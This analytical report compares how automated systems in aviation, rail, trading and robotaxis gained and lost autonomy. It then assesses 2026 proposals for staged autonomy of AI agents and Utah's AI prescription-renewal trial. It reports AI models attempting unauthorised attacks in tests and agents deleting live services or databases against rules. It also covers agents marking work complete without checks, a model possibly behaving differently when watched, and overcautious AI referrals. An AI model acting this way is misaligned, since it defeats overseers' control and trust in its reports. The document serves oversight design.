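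METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. OpenAI also worked with METR and another outside group, Redwood Research. Nolan reports that Redwood attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's models to the pursuit of high scores rather than a longer-term scheme.

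The UK AI Security Institute observed Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in its own test, so its evidence doesn't depend on a company's account. Constellation Research reports that the institute found 19 instances in which Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks. But the institute relies on companies for models to test, and the incident in its test shows that outside testers can also lose control of a model.

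The pauses are harder to check than the incidents. A halted training run leaves no public trace, unlike an airline's grounded aircraft, so an outsider would need access to the company's computing records to verify it. The METR review that Anthropic describes covers the incidents but not whether each paused activity met its conditions before restarting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

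## The cases compared: what led to more autonomy and what led to less

Adler's objection to "ad hoc decisions" would apply to many older cases too. Airliners must meet published numerical requirements before they land in fog or fly far from an airport, but most of the other systems gained and lost autonomy without any such requirements. The entries below cover one main withdrawal of autonomy for each system.

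| Case | Who decided | Evidence for expansion | Trigger for withdrawal | How much was withdrawn | Time to restoration | Evidence for restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC10 automatic landing | Regulator, then British Airways | Test flights and simulation | Repeated disconnections | All automatic landing | Apparently never | None |
| US low-visibility landing | FAA | Simulation, test flights, landings in good weather | New 5G signals | Landings at affected airports | Weeks for most of the fleet, in part | Tests of each altimeter model |
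| Boeing 787 engines | FAA | Engine shutdown rate | Cracked blades that threatened both engines | Diversion limit cut from 330 to 140 minutes | Partial by 2019 | Redesigned blades |
| Boeing 787 batteries | FAA | Special conditions | Two battery failures in nine days | All flights | Three months | Better containment |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing and FAA | Assumptions about pilots' reactions | Two crashes | All flights | 20 months | New software, flight tests, pilot training |
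| Washington metro | WMATA, later with WMSC | Part of the original design | Collision after train detection failed | Automatic driving on all lines | 15½ to 16 years | Repaired circuits and a hazard review |
| Program trading | Firms, then the NYSE | None required | 1987 crash | Some index arbitrage orders | About 19 years | An argument without measurements |
| Tesla Autopilot | Tesla, under pressure from NHTSA | Tesla's own testing | Crashes with inattentive drivers | Nothing switched off, but stricter driver checks | Not applicable | Not applicable |
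| Cruise | California DMV and CPUC | Company tests and assurances | A dragged pedestrian and an incomplete account of it | All driverless operation in the state | Never | None |
| Waymo on freeways | California DMV | Company tests and service record | Cars entering closed work zones | Driverless freeway driving in the state | Still barred in mid-November 2026 | Must show it can handle work zones |
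| Amazon's Kiro agent | Amazon | Not published | Deletion of a live service | Changes to live systems without peer review | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Its own judgement | Models broke into real systems | All its own tests of this kind | Under six weeks | Isolation and live monitoring |

### What settled the expansions

Almost every expansion had a commercial motive, so it is more useful to ask what settled the decision.

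The clearest case of a numerical requirement leading to more trust is long flights by twin-engine airliners. The requirement worked because engine shutdowns are common enough to count. A fleet with a shutdown rate exactly at the limit for 180-minute approval would have about five shutdowns in the 250,000 engine-hours that the FAA normally examined, but might go decades without a double failure. California's mileage requirements for robotaxis are also numerical, but much weaker.

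Demonstrations mattered more for automatic landing, the Boeing 777's early approval, Waymo's expansion and the return of automatic train operation in Washington. In these cases, regulators accepted design arguments, tests and limited service together as evidence because nobody could measure the rate of fatal accidents directly.

In two cases, automated systems gained autonomy because people had failed. Congress required automatic braking on railways after a driver who was texting passed a red signal. Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code after finding that people rarely refused dangerous commands.

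Commercial pressure had the most influence where no outsider had to approve the change, as with trading programs and Tesla's driving features. MCAS is a partial example, since Boeing had a commercial reason to make it sound minor.

User habit is the best description of the rise in auto-approve among programmers, although self-selection may explain much of it.

### What triggered the withdrawals, and how far they went

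Most withdrawals followed a failure of the system itself. Some followed a failure elsewhere, most clearly in Washington, where WMATA suspended automatic driving because train detection had failed. The curbs on program trading were similar, because the programs were only one of several causes of the 1987 crash. The 5G restrictions were a response to changed conditions. Concealment was a stated reason only in the Cruise case, where a dangerous fault also gave the DMV reason to act.

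The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't fit any of these groups well, because the government was concerned about people misusing the models.

Authorities tended to stop all use of a system when they could not separate safe uses from dangerous ones. MCAS, for example, could activate on an ordinary climb, and nobody knew why the 787's batteries had failed. Authorities set narrower limits when they could identify the dangerous part, such as engines with certain blades, runways near transmitters, or freeways. Washington's WMATA was an exception. It stopped automatic driving everywhere, even though something other than the automatic driving had failed.

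The available powers also mattered, since the DMV gained the power to restrict part of a driverless service only after it had suspended Cruise.

### Is trust gained slowly and lost quickly?

Aviation often fits this claim. Engineers began work on blind landing in 1945, but no airliner landed in blind conditions until 1966. The FAA took 35 years to extend the limit for twin-engine airliners from 60 minutes to 180, but in 2018 it gave airlines three days to apply a much shorter limit to some 787s.

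But autonomy and authority can also grow very fast and be withdrawn slowly. Boeing's programme leaders approved a fourfold increase in MCAS's authority on a single day, and Tesla extended Full Self-Driving to every North American buyer who asked for it. Tesla did not recall Autopilot until more than seven years after the fatal crash in Florida, and the MAX kept flying for over four months after its first crash.

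Much of this difference comes from who bears the burden of proof. An airline must show that it can land safely in fog before it may do so. Tesla could release a feature first, and NHTSA then had to establish a defect before it could force a change. Requiring the operator to prove safety first makes trust slow to gain and easy to lose, while requiring the regulator to prove a defect does the reverse. The MAX does not fit neatly, because although Boeing needed approval beforehand, the FAA still wanted evidence connecting the two crashes before it would ground the aircraft.

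### Do withdrawals follow evidence of risk?

Regulators usually restrict operations when there is evidence of a new risk, and that evidence need not be an accident. The FAA restricted landings near 5G transmitters before any crash, and it shortened the diversions allowed for the 787 before cracked engine blades had caused any aircraft to lose both engines.

Regulators and operators often kept automated systems in service despite evidence of risk. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after its own staff had predicted more crashes, and WMATA kept running trains automatically after the near-collisions of 2005.

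Some withdrawals were based on little evidence. WMATA suspended automatic driving although it had not malfunctioned, and Anthropic says it delayed training its next model without being prompted by an incident.

### Does restoration need proof that the cause was fixed?

The MAX and the 787's engines fit this claim best, since engineers had identified the faults and regulators required a redesign. But after its battery failures, the 787 returned to service even though investigators had not found the root cause. In the 2010 flash crash, futures trading resumed after a five-second pause, and researchers still dispute what caused the crash. Waymo restarted freeway trips after a software update, but just over three months later its cars again entered a closed work zone.

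When the cause of a failure is unknown, containing the harm can sometimes be enough, as with the steel box around the 787's battery and the isolation of AI models from the internet. Waymo had no equivalent protection, so its return depended on whether the new software recognised closures.

Fixing the cause was not always enough to restore autonomy. Cruise recalled its cars to correct the pullover fault but never regained its driverless permits. Greater Greater Washington's *While still working on train automation, Metro makes moves* attributes the Washington Metro's long suspension of train automation to changed priorities and the passage of time.

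### Why people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err

Psychologists have tested a narrower version of the claim that trust is easily lost. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Participants forecast either how well business students would do or how US states would rank by number of departing airline passengers. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see a statistical model's forecasts, a human's, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

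The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error in the student task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human, though in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

Part of the lost confidence was justified. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles of a student's true score 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts said 28%. The average bonus implies that the true figure was about 18%, so seeing the errors made people's view of the model more accurate. But the same group still overestimated their own ability. They thought their own forecasts would be that close 33% of the time, when participants actually managed about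 14%.

Something similar could happen after an accident, when investigators have documented the machine's errors in detail but nobody has measured the errors of the person who will replace it. The experiments can't establish this, because a regulator has far more information than a participant choosing between two forecasts for a few dollars.

Later research suggests that algorithm aversion is less general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This fits the earlier finding that people who had not seen the model's forecasts were more confident in it than in the human. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own estimate. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and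 Logg and colleagues report that this made them less accurate.

The average bias against AI across many experiments is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations in favour of humans. If responses are normally distributed, a random response to the human option would be more favourable than a random response to the AI option about 56% of the time. MIT Sloan reports that another analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not need to be personalised.

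One experiment contradicts the original finding more directly. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* followed people through a series of forecasts and did not find aversion immediately after an otherwise good algorithm gave bad advice. But the experiment had only 87 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

People may also penalise whatever is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described an admissions officer or an algorithm that had failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When officers were the usual method, 55% of participants still recommended officers after an officer made these errors, but only 11% recommended algorithms after an algorithm made them. When algorithms were the usual method, the figures were 18% for officers and 19% for algorithms. Participants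 still judged the algorithm's mistakes somewhat more harshly.

This may help explain why the FAA responded to accidents involving autopilots by encouraging hand-flying, without restricting the autopilots, which had long been normal equipment. The agency also believed that autopilots had made flying safer, which was a better reason not to restrict them.

People also give a system more autonomy when they can intervene. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Similarly, experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval but interrupt it more often.

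With chatbots, the greater problem may be that trust starts too high. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. On the last question of one experiment, the AI argued against a participant's confident, correct answer. Among participants who had been told the right answer after each earlier question, the AI persuaded 67% if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore lost trust only when they found out about the errors, and many users of coding agents may never find out about theirs.

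In another experiment, all participants received feedback and some had human advisers. AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been right only half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers persuaded 51% if they had always been right and 45% if they had been right half the time. Errors therefore reduced the AI's persuasiveness more, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, although it still did no worse than the humans. But the comparison measures skill at arguing as well as trust, because the AI's messages were about four times as long.

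### Cases with good records

All of these cases have unusually good public records, often because an accident led to an investigation, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often autonomy goes wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 expansions of autonomy fail, and investigators or journalists document half of the failures but only 1% of the successes. The public record would contain 50 failures and nine successes, so about 85% of the documented cases would be failures, even though only 10% of all expansions failed.

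Successful systems produce few documents. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Honolulu and several cities in Europe and Asia run trains with no staff on board. A line that had never lost its permission would have no records comparable to Washington's inspection reports. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved automatic door operation on the Red Line as well as automatic driving. If the doors work well, they will generate far less paperwork than the station overruns.

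Quiet withdrawals are just as easy to miss. British Airways' decision to remove automatic landing from the VC10 is known in detail largely because a former scientist wrote a history of it. A programmer who turns off auto-approve after a bad experience usually leaves no public record.

This bias matters less for the counterexamples, because one well-documented exception shows that a pattern is not universal, however unusual the case. But neither a single exception nor a count of the table's rows can show how common such exceptions are. The cases also aren't independent, since the FAA decided several of them and applied lessons from one to the next.

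## Should AI agents earn autonomy step by step?

An airline must earn permission to land in fog in stages, producing specified evidence at each one, whereas a programmer can take seconds to let a coding agent act without asking permission. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed staged systems for AI agents, and Utah began trying one for medical prescriptions. The approach rests on assumptions that hold for only some kinds of work.

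### The argument for a ladder

When a company first deploys an agent, it doesn't know how often the agent will fail at real work. It can start with small tasks under close supervision, learn the failure rate while mistakes are cheap, and supervise less if the record is good. For a good record at one step to justify the next, four premises must hold:

1. Past performance predicts future performance.
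2. The tasks at one step resemble the tasks at the next.
3. Somebody notices the failures.
4. Somebody can withdraw permission before the failures do serious harm.

Past performance is a good guide to future performance if the agent and its surroundings stay the same. Jet engines come close to meeting this condition, since a new engine of an approved type behaves much like earlier ones. But the company that supplies an AI agent can replace the model behind it overnight.

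Tasks tend to change as permission grows, because people give harder work to an agent they trust. Removing the supervisor also changes the work, because no one corrects the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent drafts 3,000 refunds and a clerk corrects 40 before they go out. Customers receive 3,000 correct refunds, but the agent alone would have got 40 wrong, so the company should count every correction as a failure. The company also needs a check that the agent must pass before it gets wider authority. Boeing had no such check when it let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far.

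Failures are easy to miss when the only sign of success is the agent's own report that it has finished. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with a coding agent and estimates that in 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code, no independent check followed the last edit. The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them with no check between the edit and the claim. The sessions came from one developer, and the data would not include tests the developer ran outside the agent, so the true share of unchecked work may be lower. However, work counted as checked even if the code failed the check.

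The fourth premise depends mostly on speed. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and reducing its autonomy afterwards could only have prevented another deletion.

Even if these premises are only roughly true, giving an agent limited autonomy at first is usually safer than giving it full autonomy on the first day, because an early failure affects fewer people. Extending autonomy step by step can still do harm if people mistake a clean record for proof that the system is safe and stop watching it, as some drivers apparently did with Tesla's Autopilot.

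### How the 2026 proposals work

Permission can belong to a skill instead of to a whole agent. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an agent that at first only observes. For each skill it then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, later proposes actions that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Promotion depends largely on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. Once the agent has begun producing drafts, a skill moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

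- The correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The rate is at or below a set limit.
- Enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, if a validated way of scoring them exists.
- A person has authorised the promotion.

Suppose a person corrects 12, 9, 6 and 3 outputs in successive batches of 100, and the limit is 5%. The skill meets the first two conditions after the fourth batch. Demotion happens automatically if the correction rate rises above another limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

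Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an excellent agent whose correction rate was already zero three batches ago, because that rate cannot fall. A more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a similar scheme with two useful protections. Sensitive actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, always need approval, however well the agent has done elsewhere. The agent also cannot edit its own trust level. Ordinary code outside the AI model checks that level before any action takes effect, whereas PocketOS's written prohibition had no such check to enforce it.

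A different proposal concentrates on how fast permission should rise and fall. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, combine three measurements, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each of the six levels of authority corresponds to a band of scores. An agent rises one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current band. If its score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent falls immediately to the level for its new score.

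In 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline, this rule cut authority immediately, while a rule that was equally slow in both directions took two more intervals. The faster rule did worse when the decline was gradual. A score that slides from 0.70 to 0.40 in steps of 0.05 never drops by more than 0.10 at once, so the agent keeps all its authority. When the researchers spread the decline over 5 to 20 intervals, agents under the faster rule held more authority than their scores justified for about 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals in the declining phase, compared with about 10 under the slower rule. An obvious remedy is a second trigger based on how low the score is, but the researchers have not tested one.

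Evidence can also stop applying when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. Tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain valid after a market shock, but they no longer apply, so the agent's trading limits shrink even though nobody has changed the agent. The FAA applied the same reasoning to radio altimeters when 5G services arrived. Shajari's system also numbers each version of an agent's authority. If the limits shrink while an order is queued, the system rejects the order because it carries the old number.

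Khan and Kumar K S propose automatically demoting a coding agent if a model upgrade makes it leave more work unchecked. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a certificate that covers only one version of an agent, used within stated limits.

Researchers have tested parts of these schemes, but none of the tests below compared agents promoted in steps with agents given the same permission all at once.

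| Proposal | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | The quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts per comparison, as scored by another AI model, but not the rules for promotion |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Nothing yet |
| Shihab and colleagues | Promotion and demotion in simulated runs, without a real agent |
| Shajari | Shrinking and restoring authority, and rejecting outdated orders, with a simulated broker |
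| Khan and Kumar K S | How often a real coding agent's work went unchecked, but not the proposed gates |
| Tuan and Sanyal | How well automatically generated test scenarios covered 125 regulatory requirements |

In the last of these tests, the best method covered 48.3% of the requirements, so an agent could pass every scenario without being tested on the rest.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

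In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but that Utah can temporarily waive its own rules for AI trials. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start new treatments or renew controlled drugs.

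The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

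Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, a much stricter requirement than the agreement's 250 patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure as the agreement and counts 192 drugs. If each patient renews one prescription, doctors will see fewer than two cases per drug on average before review is relaxed.

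By the 3/n rule, 250 cases without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. Checking every case in the second phase could lower that bound to about 0.24%. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, and a sample of 100 patients could add little evidence.

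The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the scores needed to pass. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves to phase two. Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked for the trial to stop. Officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens once doctors stop approving every renewal.

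The state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

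Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher figure, 97%, for the share of renewals that either the first doctor or a second one found appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. To find wrong approvals, second doctors would also need to re-examine some renewals that the first had accepted.

A fairer comparison is how often doctors agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. This is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The reviewers also judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the doctor wouldn't know about it, and both could approve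 the same unsafe renewal.

Agreement also measures harm only indirectly, and harm may not appear until weeks after a renewal. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

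Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but Fierce Healthcare found the trial still in phase one after seven months. The delay suggests that the gate is holding the company back, though slow patient recruitment could also explain it. Meanwhile, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, and the state has asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 other proposals.

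### Objections and replies

**A track record may no longer apply after a model update.** Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found it too cautious. The tuned system would differ from the one the doctors had reviewed, but the phases are based on the number of patients, regardless of software version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

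The usual reply is to requalify the system after each important change. Airlines do this when they install new flight-control equipment, and part of their earlier record still counts. Requalification is harder for an agent that keeps learning. Weber and Taneja's design uses each correction to steer later outputs, sometimes within hours, so the agent has always changed at least slightly between earning a promotion and receiving it.

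The same flaw can make every copy of an agent fail, which is called a common-cause failure, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent records. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow operation at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Other copies of the agent would have made the same mistake on similar names.

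Before giving an AI agent more autonomy, a company can count the kinds of task it has done rather than the total number of tasks. It can also extend autonomy to a few copies before the rest. One advantage of shared software is that a single correction fixes every copy.

**Good average scores can hide inconsistency.** An agent with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed five times in a row only 86% of the time. Larsen and Moghaddam point out that one successful demonstration can hide unreliability that appears only when the agent repeats the work. An average also doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in one kind of task.

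Gates can allow for this by repeating tasks with small changes and requiring the agent to succeed every time. Keeping a separate record for each skill also helps. An agent that fails at random on 3% of tasks needs checking on all of them, but if it always fails on the same 3% and someone has identified which tasks those are, it can safely do the rest.

**Safe agents may form a less safe team.** Each agent may leave the checking to another, and one agent's mistake can become the starting point for the rest. Larsen and Moghaddam identify a related risk in their own design, where agents coordinate through shared files. An attacker's instructions in one file could reach every agent that reads it. Making one agent responsible for checking might reduce the risk of unchecked mistakes, but only a test of the whole team could show that. A company should therefore treat a new team as a new system and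 start it with less autonomy, even if every member has a good record alone.

**A model may behave differently when it thinks someone is judging it.** This is the hardest objection to answer with more data, because a model that behaves well only under supervision produces the same clean record as one that always behaves well. The model that stopped its own attack during Anthropic's tests usually continued in reruns, so one good outcome is weak evidence of what a model would do unwatched.

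Random checks on real work are better than a probation period with an obvious end. If the agent can't tell which tasks someone will examine, it has less opportunity to behave differently on the others. But checks after the fact come too late to prevent a single very harmful action, so the agent's authority needs limits that don't depend on its motives.

**Some first failures cannot be undone.** Granting autonomy step by step normally relies on learning from failures, which doesn't help if the first one is a disaster. Sometimes a harmless, more common event can serve as a proxy for the disaster, as shutdowns of one engine did for the loss of both. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an attempt to delete live data, blocked by a permission system. Counting these attempts would give early warning of an agent that oversteps, but not of disasters with other causes.

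### What 3,000 clean tasks are worth

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 tasks under review without a failure, and its owner wants to let it do 10,000 a day unsupervised. The 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 0.1%. At that rate, the agent could still fail up to ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. It would complete another 3,000 tasks in just over seven hours at the new volume.

The bound assumes that the reviewers noticed every failure, that the tasks were independent, and that the agent has not changed. The figures below show how much each assumption matters.

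| Situation | Highest failure rate the record allows | Failures a day at 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 0.1% | 10 |
| Reviewers notice half of all failures | 0.2% | 20 |
| Reviewers notice one failure in 20 | 2% | 200 |
| The tasks were 300 kinds, each repeated ten times | 1% | 100 |
| A new model replaces the old one | No bound | Unknown |
| The new model then completes 300 reviewed tasks without a failure | 1% | 100 |

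Tired testers in the study that Anthropic commissioned refused roughly one in 20 dangerous commands, so the third row is realistic for a reviewer who clicks through prompts all day. The calculation for the fourth row treats each kind of task as a single trial.

After a model change, the owner still has the limits on the agent's authority, the monitoring, and 3,000 tasks with known good results. Rerunning those tasks on the new model takes little effort and can find faults, but it can't fully show what would happen if the new model took a different action partway through a task. Reviewing the new model's work on fresh tasks gives better evidence. If its failure rate has risen to 1%, 300 reviewed tasks have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. To return to the original bound of 0.1%, the owner needs to review another 3,000 tasks.

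Spot checks reduce the remaining risk more slowly than they appear to. If reviewers examine 5% of the work and the agent fails ten times a day, they have about a 40% chance of seeing a failure on a given day. On average, the first failure they see will be the agent's 20th. The 5% to 10% monthly sample in Utah's third phase has the same limitation, since doctors examine only one of every 10 to 20 errors on average.

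Ten failures a day may be acceptable if each is a badly sorted email, but not if each is a deleted database, which could ruin the company. To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once a year at this volume, the owner would need to see it complete about 11 million tasks without a failure, which would take three years.

### Which tasks suit a ladder

Granting autonomy step by step suits frequent, repetitive work where people can check results quickly and reverse mistakes easily. Good examples are sorting support requests and editing code in a project with reliable tests and a saved history. The agent soon builds a useful record, and its owner can learn from failures that do little harm.

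Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil. They contrast a coding agent whose changes people can undo in a shared code history with an agent that sends irreversible commands to a chemical process. They would limit an agent's autonomy according to the possible harm, however capable it is, and they expect most agents to stay at the lowest three of their five levels.

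Prescription renewals fall between these examples. They are frequent and similar, so agreement with doctors is easy to measure, but harm may be slow to appear and hard to reverse. Granting autonomy step by step is reasonable here if the state tracks patients' health as well as agreement with doctors, and keeps separate records for drugs with different risks. Doctronic's list includes both a vitamin supplement and a blood thinner, and a good record with one is poor evidence about the other.

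Rare or irreversible actions need safeguards that work from the first attempt. Spending limits, isolation from the internet and accounts that can't delete live data all restrict the damage even if the agent's record turns out to be misleading. These safeguards are also needed where attackers can choose the agent's inputs, because months of ordinary use provide little evidence of how the agent will handle an attack designed to succeed. An automated check such as Claude Code's auto mode can add protection, but it misses some dangerous actions, so it is a poor defence against a disaster on its own.

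Companies can sometimes change a task to make it suitable for step-by-step autonomy. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, someone can find and correct a wrong deletion. If payments wait an hour before they leave the bank, a monitor has time to stop them. For actions that nobody can delay or reverse, such as publishing confidential data, a person should approve the plan in advance, with enough time and information to judge it. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission prompts, perhaps because plans are easier to judge.
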